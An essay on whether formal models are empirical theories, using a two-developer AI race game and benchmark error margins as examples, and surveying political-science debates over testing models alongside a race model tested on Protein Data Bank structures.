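# Are formal models of AI developers and AI evaluations empirical theories?

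## Formal models, statistical models and what makes either one empirical

A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, stated mathematically, from which a researcher deduces conclusions. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to model how competing AI developers might trade safety against speed. They use statistical models to infer what an AI system can do from its test results. Philosophers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether such models are theories that observation could refute, aids to reasoning, or scenarios built on chosen numbers.

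*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example from game theory, proves that under its assumptions, teams racing to build the first powerful AI will skimp on safety when doing so gives them enough of a lead. A hypothetical statistical example is a report that an AI system correctly answered 70% of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), plus or minus 6 points. The proof contains no data, and although the score does, its 6-point margin rests on assumptions that nobody observed.

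### A game with two developers

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which competitors gain from finishing first and can go faster by giving up safety or quality. A small example, similar to but simpler than the model by Armstrong and colleagues, has two equally skilled developers, A and B. Each chooses between Careful and Fast without seeing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one chooses Fast, that developer finishes first 75% of the time. A Careful winner never causes a disaster, and a Fast winner causes one 20% of the time. Each developer values its own success at 1 and values both a disaster and the rival's success at 0.

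These numbers determine each player's payoff, which is the value that player can expect from each combination of choices. For instance, when A is Fast and B is Careful, A's payoff is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.60 |
| A is Fast | 0.60, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.40 |

A gets more from Fast whether B chooses Fast (0.40 against 0.25) or not (0.60 against 0.50), and the same holds for B. So both choose Fast. This is the game's only equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Each developer gets 0.40 instead of the 0.50 each would get if neither chose Fast, and there is a 20% chance of disaster, which neither wanted.

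Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" for how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of e, the rival's success is worth 1 − e to the team. The table above assumes an enmity of 1. If enmity falls to 0.2, Careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does (0.90 against 0.80 if the rival is Careful, 0.73 against 0.72 if it is Fast), and the risk of disaster falls to zero. A prediction like this, about how behaviour changes when one condition changes, is called a comparative static. Between 0.25 and 0.6 the game has two equilibria, one with both developers Careful and one with both Fast, and the assumptions don't determine which will occur. The model therefore rules out less over that range, so fewer observations could contradict it.

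Published race models are richer, but they produce conclusions of the same two kinds. In the version by Armstrong and colleagues where no team knows anyone's capability, the equilibrium risk of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$ when $\mu < en$, where n is the number of teams and $\mu$ measures how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting. With $\mu$ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to a full race. Under certain conditions, the only equilibrium outcome from the starting position it considers is that both firms race forever. Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour slowing down.

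### The theorem and the claim about a real case

"If the assumptions hold, both developers go Fast" is a theorem, so only a mistake in the algebra could refute it, not a fact about any company. Clarke and Primo (2007), in *Modernizing Political Science*, compare a model to a definition. A Newtonian particle system is defined as any system that obeys Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, so it would make no sense to look for evidence against the definition.

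Evidence bears instead on the claim that some real situation is like the model. For example, the claim that two AI companies are now in such a race implies that reducing safety to go faster raises a company's chance of winning, that the companies care enough about winning, and that they respond to each other as an equilibrium requires. The last implication is easy to overlook. Armstrong and colleagues explicitly assume that teams choose according to equilibrium, and remark that this could come about if each team kept cutting its safety a little in response to the others. Real teams might not behave that way.

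The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes an empirical claim when it says that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. This may well be true, but whether it is depends on how customers and competitors behave, which has to be observed. A theorem in which the fastest developer wins can't provide that evidence, because it assumes that speed wins.

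### The same division inside a benchmark score

Suppose the imaginary benchmark has 224 questions and the system answered 157 of them, or 70%, correctly. To put an error margin on that figure, an analyst has to assume something about how the data arose. The usual assumption is that the 224 questions are random draws from a super-population, a much larger, unseen set of similar questions. The share of that larger set that the system would answer correctly is the estimand, the unknown quantity being estimated, and the 70% is the estimate. Given this assumption, it follows mathematically that a margin of about 6 points either way will include the true share in roughly 95 of 100 repetitions.

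There is a theorem here too, and like the one about the race, it can't be refuted by evidence. The claim that could be wrong is that these questions are like random draws from a population anyone cares about. In most cases, experts wrote the questions or collected them from examinations and then threw some out, without drawing them from any population.

Analysts also choose the estimand. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of questions. If the system gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is 70% with no sampling error, and the 6 points apply only to its generalized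 accuracy. The choice can change the verdict when two systems are compared, because, as NIST's announcement, *New Report* (2026), points out, they may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Social scientists have had the same trouble with their statistics. *What Is Your Estimand?*, a methodological article for social scientists, argues that researchers should define the target quantity outside any statistical model, so that readers can judge whether the model is a good way to estimate it. Similarly, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that anyone who uses the error on a test set to infer a machine learning model's expected error on unseen data must defend the "generalization conditions", the assumptions that connect the two.

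### When a prediction fails

A researcher could test the prediction about enmity by studying two rival companies that sign a cooperation agreement, which she expects to make them more careful. The game has no variable for anything that a company publishes, so she measures safety effort by counting the days of testing before each release. She assumes that this count reflects safety effort and that the agreement lowered enmity. Both are auxiliary assumptions, which are needed to connect a model to observations.

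The number of testing days does not rise. The companies may not choose in the way the model assumes, or the agreement may have been for show. Enmity may have fallen, but only from 1 to 0.7, which in the game above is still too high to make anyone Careful. Or the companies may have automated their tests and now do in a week what used to take a month, in which case they became more careful and her measure did not capture it. The failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

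Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in the early twentieth century. He wrote that an experiment that contradicts a prediction proves that the physicist's assumptions contain an error, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers again postulated another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. But Vulcan did not exist; the error was in Newton's mechanics, and astronomers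 had no satisfactory explanation of Mercury's orbit until Einstein's general relativity.

This problem is common with benchmarks. If the system that scored 70% gets only 55% on a new set of questions, supposedly of the same kind, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The old questions may have leaked into the system's training data, the new ones may be harder, or the second team of testers may have used different instructions or a stricter marking scheme. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) treats a benchmark result as an observation that depends on seven things: the AI model, the benchmark, its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. A change in any of these could lower the score.

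Testing is still possible despite these problems. The testers can run both sets of questions on the same system with the same instructions, budget and marking, which rules out most of the possible reasons for a failed prediction. The researcher with the cooperation agreement can ask what the companies' tests covered instead of relying on the number of days. An excuse for a failed prediction is worth considering when it can be checked separately, as astronomers could check the excuse for Uranus with a telescope.

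A successful prediction also needs scrutiny. If the days of testing had risen after the agreement, a new law passed in the same month might have been the reason. Identification is the argument that an observed difference is due to the cause in question and not to something else. A laboratory experiment supplies much of that argument by assigning people to conditions at random, but it requires a new auxiliary assumption, that volunteers playing for small sums behave like companies playing for very large ones. Analysing the results also requires a statistical model. In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, Clarke objected on these grounds to the usual picture of testing a theory against the facts, saying that a theoretical model is only ever compared with a model of the data and that both are partial and flawed. A test of a race model is therefore subject to every weakness of the statistics used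 to run it.

### Assumptions, predictions and rivals

A researcher can aim a test at a model's assumptions, at its predictions, or at the choice between the model and a rival.

Testing an assumption is worthwhile when the conclusion depends on it and nobody yet knows whether it is true. Clarke and Primo see little value in testing assumptions, because researchers generally know beforehand that the assumptions are false. This is true of exact values, since nobody believes that an AI company's enmity is precisely 1. But in the game above, Fast is the better choice whenever enmity is higher than 0.6. The conclusion needs only this weaker assumption, and nobody yet knows whether it holds.

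A correct prediction does not show that a model's assumptions are true, because true assumptions guarantee true predictions but false assumptions can yield them too. Companies might shorten their tests when a competitor appears because each fears losing the race, as the model assumes, or because investors who read about the competitor start asking for revenue. The prediction would be correct in either case. In practice, comparative statics, which predict how an outcome changes when conditions change, are easier to test than predicted levels. A researcher can sometimes see testing shrink after a rival arrives but has no way to check a figure such as "a 20% chance of disaster".

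Testing two explanations against each other requires a case where they predict different things. Morton (1999), in *Evaluating Alternative Models*, a chapter of a guide for political scientists, warns that apparent rivals, such as explanations of why donors give to political campaigns, may turn out to be special cases of one general model, in which case comparing them settles little. When models are real rivals, the comparison can be quite direct. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares a model in which a single index of capability accounts for an AI system's benchmark scores with one that uses several separate factors, by taking the difference between their prediction errors. Even so, its predictive tests and its tests of the scores' internal structure gave conflicting results for economic benchmarks.

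### Conceptual, calibrated, tested

A model can have one of three standings, depending on what its users have done with it.

The two-developer game is a conceptual model, which means its purpose is to clarify reasoning. It shows that developers can choose unsafe development without being careless or badly informed, since both know the 20% figure and go Fast anyway. Someone who believed otherwise can learn this from the model without any data. The right criticisms of such a model are that its conclusion does not follow, or that it follows only because of some arbitrary detail. Weisberg notes in *Validating Idealized Models* that the classical theory of confirmation concerns the truth of hypotheses, which makes it a poor guide to models that nobody intended as truthful representations.

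Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces given target values, which may be data or judgments. Suppose the game's 20% risk from a hurried AI project came from a panel of experts. If the game then yields a 20% chance of disaster, the agreement is no evidence for the game, because the modeller put the number in. Calibration helps show how large the effects are and which inputs matter. If the risk of a Fast win is cut to 10%, Fast becomes the better choice at any enmity above 0.3, instead of above 0.6. Making hurried development safer thus makes hurrying more attractive, and the drop from 0.6 to 0.3 measures by how much, provided the panel was right. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses calibration in this way on a larger scale. It describes its mechanisms as familiar and its contribution as separating the components of racing and computing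 the size of each.

A model is tested when its predictions have been compared with evidence that could have refuted them. To move a model to this standing from either of the others, someone has to derive a prediction about something that played no part in building or fitting it, say in advance what would count as failure, defend the measures, and offer an identification argument if the prediction concerns a cause. More fitting is not enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. The data could have come out otherwise, so they could count against a model that predicted this result. The paper also presents a small evolutionary model that reproduces the participants' behaviour. So far this model has only been shown to fit, and it would need a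 new experiment to count as tested.

A model that failed a fair test is as empirical as one that passed, but only for the subject on which it was tested. A race model may have been tested against good evidence about scientists competing to publish, but against none about companies competing to build AI. It is then still a conceptual model of the companies, though one that deserves more attention than a model that has never been tested.

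## The dispute in political science over what formal models are for

Asking whether a model has been tested assumes that it should be, as many political scientists believe. Johnson (2020), in *Models-As-Fables*, calls their view the standard rationale, in which researchers derive predictions from formal models and test them as hypotheses against evidence. He thinks this misdescribes what modellers do. Other critics think modellers should work this way but rarely have. Most examples in this dispute concern voters, legislatures and wars, but the arguments apply to race models and benchmark statistics with few changes.

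### False assumptions and good predictions

The economist Milton Friedman wrote the classic defence of judging theories by their predictions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), answering the perennial complaint that orthodox economics is unrealistic. He argued that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain, and that its assumptions need not describe anything real. In his best-known example, anyone can predict an expert billiard player's shots quite well by assuming that he solves the equations of motion for the balls, although he does not. By the same reasoning, the fact that no manager consults a payoff table is not an objection to the two-developer game.

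The example is persuasive partly because the conditions stay the same. If someone tilts the table, the equations still give the right shot, but the player, who learned on level tables, will probably miss. A new policy often changes the conditions under which a model's predictions were accurate. Anyone who wants to know whether they will still be accurate has to ask why they were accurate before, which means examining the model's assumptions.

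Sometimes a model's assumptions are also the only thing to argue about. Slantchev (2017) describes such a case in *On the Proper Use of Game-Theoretic Models in Conflict Studies*. An old explanation of war is mutual optimism, in which two states fight because each overrates its chances. In 2007 Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved that, in a broad class of models, mutual optimism can't cause war between rational states. A referee then cited the proof as a reason to reject a paper by Slantchev's colleague Ahmer Tarar. Slantchev and Tarar could find no mistake in the mathematics, but they eventually found two assumptions they disputed: that either state can avoid war on its own by choosing to negotiate, and that the terms of the settlement don't depend on what the states do. Slantchev compares this to supposing that Iraq could have ended its war with ISIS by ceasing to fight and imposing a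 peace that gave ISIS nothing. Fey and Ramsay were not convinced, and no calculation could settle the matter. But a reader who finds the comparison apt has a good reason, even without data, not to apply the theorem to real crises.

### The case against rational choice theory

Rational choice theory explains politics with formal models of people who pursue their goals consistently. In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), Donald Green and Ian Shapiro complained that it had produced a great deal of theory and very few successful applications. They examined the areas of American politics where the theory was most highly regarded, including voter turnout and the behaviour of legislatures. They argued that its practitioners altered their explanations after seeing the evidence, designed poor tests, and arbitrarily stopped applying the theory to subjects where the evidence went against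 it.

Voter turnout is the standard example of an explanation altered after it failed to fit the facts. A citizen who votes only to affect the result expects to gain $pB - C$, where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is the benefit of the better candidate winning and C is the cost of voting. If p is one in ten million and B is worth $10,000, then pB is a tenth of a cent, so almost nobody should vote, yet millions do. Theorists responded by adding a term, D, for the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty. In the revised model, people vote when $pB - C + D$ is positive, and since D can be any size, the equation can fit any turnout.

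Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, conceded that there was "a kernel of truth" in the complaint about testing, but defended this kind of revision. He argued that the bare idea of rationality, that people have consistent goals and pursue them efficiently, is nearly empty, so every usable model has to add particular goals, information and attitudes to risk. When a model fails, it is sensible to suppose that one of these additions was wrong and revise it, and no plausible version of falsification requires giving up rationality itself. He also objected that Green and Shapiro offered no rival theory. They wanted each model tested against an alternative explanation, but the psychological and cultural alternatives they had in mind were not developed well enough for that. Other defenders made the same objection in *The Rational Choice Controversy* (1996), a collection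 of replies that includes Dennis Chong's essay "Rational Choice Theory's Mysterious Rivals".

Johnson is right about rationality in general, but his argument does not show that any particular model is testable. The turnout equation can be tested if researchers measure D in a survey months before the election, because it then predicts who will vote and may be wrong. It can't be tested if they infer D from the fact that someone voted. Enmity in a race model raises the same problem, since a modeller can always set it high enough after the event to explain why two companies hurried.

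### What a test can teach

In July 2001 a workshop at the US National Science Foundation started the Empirical Implications of Theoretical Models (EITM) programme to bring modellers and data analysts together. Its proponents wanted theory to yield more testable hypotheses, and statistical methods to test them better. In 2004 James Granato and Frank Scioli laid out the ideal sequence: a theory, a model that identifies the causal links, deductions, a research design, and then data. The results feed back into the assumptions.

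Clarke and Primo objected that this was an old method under a new name and was already too dominant. They sampled a tenth of the articles in the three leading general journals from 2001 to 2005 and classified 46% of the sample as using or promoting it. One of the journals had even decided to publish formal theory only if it came with a data analysis, though its editors reversed the decision.

Their central argument is that a correct prediction confirms nothing, because false assumptions can also yield true predictions. A failed prediction, they argue, shows only that some assumption is false, which political scientists already know. They also reject the defence that the assumptions are approximately true, because deduction guarantees nothing about conclusions drawn from premises that are only approximately true.

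This shows that a test can't deliver certainty, but evidence can be useful without it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that two AI companies are similar enough to the two-developer game for its predictions to hold. If they are, she puts the chance that a company shortens its testing when a rival appears at 90%. If they aren't, she puts it at 30%, because companies also shorten tests for other reasons. She should then raise her 50% to 75% if the company shortens its testing, and lower it to about 13% if it doesn't. She can do this while knowing that the game's assumptions are not literally true, because she is learning about the similarity between the companies and the game, and Clarke and Primo themselves allow evidence to support claims of similarity.

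Their positive proposal is more convincing. They compare models to maps, which are neither true nor false but can be similar enough to a place for a given use. A subway map distorts distances but is still the right map for a passenger. Forecasting is only one of the five uses they list. The others are giving insight into a general class of problems, organising known facts, producing surprising statements and exploring causal mechanisms.

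Their example of a surprising statement comes from a model of budget votes by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and if the voters reject it, a fallback budget takes effect. Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. She will accept a budget of up to 120 if the fallback is 80, and up to 160 if it is 40. So a lower fallback lets the official spend more, the reverse of what most people would expect.

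A town's vote on its school budget could provide evidence against this result, which suggests that the "surprising" and "predictive" uses of models are not so separate. Still, a model can be valuable even when its predictions are plainly wrong. In the best-known model of elections, two parties converge on the position of the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side. Real parties don't do this, but Clarke and Primo point out that the model has been very fruitful because researchers can use it as a baseline for asking what keeps parties apart.

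LSE's *A Model Discipline* (2012), a review of the book-length version of their argument, accepts that some models need no data and compares them with theoretical statistics, where nobody demands an application for every theorem. But it adds that most formal modelling in political science, like most statistical work, is applied, and that criticising its assumptions is vital to finding better explanations. It is reasonable to ask for more than elegance when a modeller uses a result to explain something that happened.

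### When the variable is not what its label says

Slantchev's case against using models to generate hypotheses is more practical. He argues that researchers derive hypotheses from an interpretation of a model's variables, not from the model itself, and that the mathematics can't show whether the interpretation is right.

He illustrates this with a model of a bank president who sets his trousers on fire in the street. Only the president knows whether his bank is solvent, and burning trousers costs the president of a solvent bank less, perhaps because his bonus will cover the medical bills. In one equilibrium, only presidents of solvent banks burn their trousers, so customers deposit their money with them. The model is absurd, but relabelling "burning trousers" as "opening the books to auditors" turns it into a respectable account of why sound banks invite scrutiny, without changing the equations.

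His main example is a test of deterrence. In a model by James Fearon, a challenger decides whether to threaten a defending state, the defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger can then back down. If everyone can see beforehand that the defender is strong, only very determined challengers will make threats. Visible strength should therefore prevent some threats but make those that still occur harder to deter. Strength that the defender reveals only during the crisis should instead make the challenger more likely to back down.

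To test the second part of this, researchers needed a measure of strength that became known during the crisis. An existing dataset on deterrence seemed to have one, a variable described as the balance of forces at the point of conflict just before fighting or retreat. In 2006 Curtis Signorino and Tarar found that it had a strong effect in the direction the theory predicted. Slantchev later found that the dataset's compilers had constructed it by adjusting each state's overall military capabilities for distance and transport, all of which were known before the crisis began. The variable did not match its description, and its effect, properly understood, went against the theory.

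Slantchev tells his audience that this should not shake their confidence in the argument, because the argument makes sense. But he then describes another model, in which the defender also chooses how heavily to mobilise. Strong defenders can mobilise more, so visible strength should make a challenger more likely to back down. Both models make sense but give opposite answers, so we can't choose between them on plausibility alone, though data might help. With the variable correctly labelled, the 2006 finding fits the mobilisation model better than Fearon's. Because this match was noticed after the result was known, a proper test would need new data, but that is a reason to test more carefully rather than to give up testing.

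### Models as fables, and the policies people draw from them

Slantchev instead proposes using models to tell stories and think through concepts, following Johnson. In *Models Among the Political Theorists* (2014), Johnson had already argued that philosophers such as John Rawls rely on models for much the same reasons as other political scientists do, and that these reasons have little to do with testing predictions. In *Models-As-Fables*, Johnson compares models to Aesop's fables, which use very specific stories, such as one about a fox and some grapes, to convey something general.

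Fearon's bargaining model of war, which is separate from his model of deterrence, shows how much a story of this kind can teach. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1, so A can expect 0.5 from fighting and B 0.3. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war would. In general, both sides prefer peace if A's share is between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$, where $p$ is A's chance of winning and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two sides' costs. This range exists whenever war is costly. The puzzle is then why states ever fight, and one answer is hidden information. If B's true cost is only 0.02, B can expect 0.38 from war. If A believes B's cost is 0.1, it may demand 0.7, leaving B with 0.3, and B will fight.

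The version without hidden information wrongly predicts that wars never happen. Slantchev is surely right that it is valuable anyway. It turned a vague question about the causes of war into a specific one about what prevents a bargain that both sides would prefer to war.

Policy advice is harder to draw from a story. Suppose a government could pay for a technique that halves the risk from hurried AI development, from 20% to 10%, in the two-developer game. If the developers' enmity is 1, both are Fast with or without the technique, and the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 10%. If their enmity is 0.5 and both happen to be Careful, there is no risk without the technique. Introducing it makes Fast the better choice for both, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%. It is worth knowing that safer technology can encourage haste, but to decide whether to pay, the government also needs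 to find out how much these developers mind losing.

In *Models: Parables v Fables* (2010), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright notes that a fable usually comes with its moral attached, whereas a parable usually needs an interpretation from outside. A race model used as advice is closer to a parable. Its equations don't specify which companies it is about, or whether some omitted fact, such as customers who punish unsafe products, would reverse the conclusion. If no observation can count against the model itself, a government needs evidence that the case at hand resembles the model in the ways that matter before it is entitled to act on it. Johnson's view leaves room for such evidence, but it moves the testing from the model to each application, where it is easier to forget.

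### Conditional predictions, and what happens when they fail

Keith Dowding and Enzo Lenine argue in *Models, Conceptual and Predictive* (2021) that the fable view concedes too much, because a model must yield predictions if it is to explain anything. By a prediction they mean a statement of what outcome to expect under given conditions, not a forecast of a particular event. The theory of plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes without giving their dates. Predictions also vary in their level of detail, which they call granularity. The prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating, predicts only that people in such a situation will end up worse off than they could have been. Dowding and Lenine call this a coarse prediction where Johnson would call it a moral, and they admit that this part of the disagreement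 may be about words.

Other models make more detailed predictions. One is a game of international crisis by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, in which two states choose between demands and force. It has eight possible outcomes, ranging from the status quo to a war started by either side. Researchers have compared the model with data on all the outcomes, a much more demanding test than checking only whether war occurred.

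Modellers' responses to failed predictions pose a difficulty for this view. In years of prisoner's dilemma experiments, psychologists and economists found more cooperation than the game predicts. Game theorists replied that the volunteers were in effect playing repeatedly, did not have the preferences the game assigns them, or had misunderstood the rules. Any of these may have been true. But Dowding and Lenine themselves cite the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a theory's content lies in what it excludes, and if every cooperative volunteer turns out to have been playing some other game, the dilemma excludes nothing. It regains content only when experimenters establish the players' preferences and understanding before seeing their choices.

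It is also hard to name a formal model in political science that researchers abandoned because a prediction failed. Dowding and Lenine list many papers that test formal models but give no example of a model abandoned for this reason. The median-voter model survived, as did the models of legislative bargaining that assume everyone knows everything and, as Clarke and Primo note, predict that vetoes and filibusters never happen. Usually a model stays in use as a baseline while others build variants with different assumptions about information or goals. This can be a good way to learn, as it was with Fearon's puzzle, but it means that a model's survival is weak evidence that it has passed any test. Slantchev adds that studies rejecting a model seldom get published, so there may have been more failures than the journals show.

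A model can also appear to fail because someone has derived its predictions incorrectly. Dowding and Lenine, for example, write that Newton's law of gravitation is false because it makes gravity weaken with the square of distance, whereas tidal forces weaken with the cube. Newton's law in fact predicts this. Tides arise because the moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on its centre, and under an inverse-square law the difference between those two pulls falls off roughly as the cube of the distance. Since this mistake can happen even with such a well-known law, anyone who reports that the data contradict a game with several equilibria should check the algebra first.

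### Holding the same things equal

Scott Ashworth, Christopher Berry and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, in *Theory and Credibility* (2021), try to connect models and data more precisely. They observe that a comparative static holds all else equal, as does a good research design, such as a randomised experiment. A finding bears on a model only if the study holds the same things constant as the model and lets the same things vary. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who also co-wrote a 2026 model of the AI race, is not the Bruce Bueno de Mesquita of the crisis game.)

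The two-developer game shows how easily they can fail to match. Suppose both developers start at an enmity of 1, so that both are Fast. A researcher who wants a clean comparison randomly picks one developer for a programme that lowers its enmity to 0.4. Its rival is still at 1 and still Fast, and the chosen developer also does better by staying Fast against a Fast rival (0.64 against 0.61). The researcher therefore finds no effect. If the programme had lowered both developers' enmity to 0.4, there would be an equilibrium in which both are Careful. The experiment and the model are both sound, but the finding doesn't show what would happen under an agreement that both companies sign. Randomisation makes this mistake easier to overlook because it makes the study look rigorous.

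Their approach therefore requires more than EITM's sequence of steps, because a researcher with a prediction and a credible experiment still has to show that both are about the same change. The approach also answers part of Slantchev's complaint. He is right that labels are a matter of interpretation, but people can argue about an interpretation variable by variable, as he did with the deterrence data.

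### What the positions demand of models in AI

The table shows what each view would require of a race model used to explain AI companies, and of a statistical model that puts a margin of error on a benchmark score.

| View | Model of AI developers | Model of test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions matter, realism doesn't | Correct predictions of what companies do, such as how long they test | Margins that hold up on new questions, even if nobody drew the old ones at random |
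| Rational choice has too few tested successes | A prediction stated beforehand, and a rival explanation to beat | A comparison with other methods, and no new excuse for each miss |
| EITM | A hypothesis deduced from the game, with a research design to test it | Explicit assumptions about how scores arise, with a check on their consequences |
| Usefulness for a purpose | A stated purpose, and enough similarity to the companies to serve it | A margin suited to its use, which may be ranking systems or approving a release |
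| Models as fables | A simple game with a clear lesson | Very little, since a margin of error has no lesson |
| Conditional predictions | The conditions under which the outcome should occur, and in how much detail | The conditions under which the margin applies, such as the type of question |
| Matching comparisons | A study that holds equal what the game holds equal | The same instructions and budget for both systems, if the claim is about the systems |

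The fable view fits race models much better than it fits test scores. A reader can learn something from a game without believing any of its numbers, but a margin of 6 points is useful only if it is about the right size. Friedman's standard is the most natural one for such a margin. To apply it, analysts can write new questions for many benchmarks by the same methods and count how often the second score lands near the first. For the imaginary system that got 70% on 224 questions, the second score should be within about 8.5 points of the first in 95% of cases. This range is wider than 6 points because chance affects both scores. If far more than one in twenty miss, the assumption of random draws is making the margins too narrow. Nobody can test race models this way, because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and they can't run their race again.

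## A race model that was tested on data from structural biology

Scientists, unlike frontier AI developers, are numerous and often race to publish. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) modelled this competition and tested the model on data from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They asked whether scientists do worse work when they fear being scooped, meaning that a rival publishes the same discovery first.

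### How long to keep working

In the model, two scientists may work on the same project. Each decides how much to invest in getting it started and, if she succeeds, how long to work on it before publishing. Working longer improves the result, with diminishing returns. Neither can see whether the other has started.

It is easiest to begin with the later decision. Let P be the project's potential, meaning what a perfect version would be worth, and let Q(m) be the share of that potential she achieves by working for a time m. The finished project is worth PQ(m). She prefers rewards sooner and discounts them at a rate r, so at the outset the project is worth $e^{-rm}PQ(m)$ to her. With no rival, she does best to stop when

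$$\frac{Q'(m)}{Q(m)} = r,$$

which is the moment when quality stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than she discounts the future.

Now suppose that whoever publishes first receives $\theta_1$ times the project's value and the other receives a smaller multiple, $\theta_2$. The rival has started with probability g, at a time equally likely to fall anywhere within $\Delta$ before or after the scientist's own start. Working longer now carries an extra cost, the risk of finishing second. Hill and Stein prove that if $\Delta$ is large enough, there is a single equilibrium in which neither scientist randomises, and both stop when

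$$\frac{Q'(m)}{Q(m)} = r + \frac{g(\theta_1-\theta_2)}{\Delta\,(2\theta_1-g(\theta_1-\theta_2))}.$$

The added term makes both stop sooner. It grows when a rival is more likely, when second place is worth less and when the two tend to start close together. Suppose, for example, that quality is $1-e^{-m}$ with m in years, r is 10% a year, $\Delta$ is one year and second place is worth half as much as first.

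| Chance that a rival has started | Time spent on the project | Share of potential achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 years | 91% |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 80% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 72% |

The project's potential, P, multiplies the whole reward, so it appears in neither equation and gives a scientist no direct reason to work faster or slower. Potential matters only through the earlier decision about how much to invest. A scientist and her rival both invest more to get into a promising project, which makes it more likely that both are working on it.

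Crowding also makes a project less attractive, but it can't cancel this effect. If the better of two projects attracted no more investment than the worse one, it would be no more crowded and no more rushed. It would then be worth more to anyone who entered it, so scientists would invest more in it. The model's key prediction is therefore that the most promising projects are the most contested, the most rushed and the worst executed. Without the model, someone might well expect the opposite, since scientists have the most reason to take care over work that matters.

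### Four conditions for a test

Hill and Stein set four conditions that a field must meet to be suitable for testing the model. Its projects must be discrete and comparable. Researchers must be able to measure how close projects are to each other, to tell who is competing with whom. They need a score for each project's potential that uses only what was known beforehand. They also need a measure of how well scientists executed the work, separate from its importance. The Protein Data Bank, a public repository of molecular structures, comes unusually close to meeting all four.

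The projects in the Protein Data Bank are comparable because nearly all aim to find the structure of a known protein. About 89% also use the same method, X-ray crystallography, in which scientists grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the bank.

Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified competing teams through the Protein Data Bank, which groups proteins with similar chains of amino acids. Teams whose proteins fall in the same group were working on almost the same thing. Journals require scientists to deposit a structure before they publish it, and the bank keeps the deposit secret until publication, or for a year if the paper never appears. Hill and Stein count a race whenever a team had already deposited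 its structure by the time a rival's became public. They give the example of two teams, at Leiden and at the University of California, Irvine, that deposited nearly identical structures a week apart in 2013. Irvine's became public in June and appeared in *Science*, and Leiden's followed in August in a less prominent journal.

The score for potential predicts how highly a structure's paper will rank in citations over its first three years. Hill and Stein built it from more than 4,000 characteristics, such as the species, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They chose the weights using the citations that papers later received, but a scientist could have known all the characteristics before starting. The score accounts for only about 18% of the variation in citation rank.

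Hill and Stein measured quality by combining three things: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model of the atoms fits data that the scientist set aside, and how many amino acids sit at implausible angles. The bank calculates or checks these measures itself, and in 2014 it ran the same checks on every older structure. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that the scores exist even when a scooped team never publishes. The time spent on a project is harder to measure, because the bank records when scientists collected their X-ray data and when they deposited the structure, but not how long they spent growing crystals, which can take longest.

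### What the data showed

Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. The more promising structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a priority race, a 60% increase from a base of about 6%. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. All three differences are in the direction the model predicts.

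Part of this pattern was already known. In 2007, Eric Brown and S. Ramaswamy showed that structures in the top general-interest journals tended to be worse than those in specialist journals. Evidence that distinguishes racing from other explanations is more informative.

One such explanation is that careless scientists are drawn to fashionable proteins. Hill and Stein therefore compared projects led by the same senior scientist. The promising ones were still worse, by roughly half a standard deviation. The difference in speed was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

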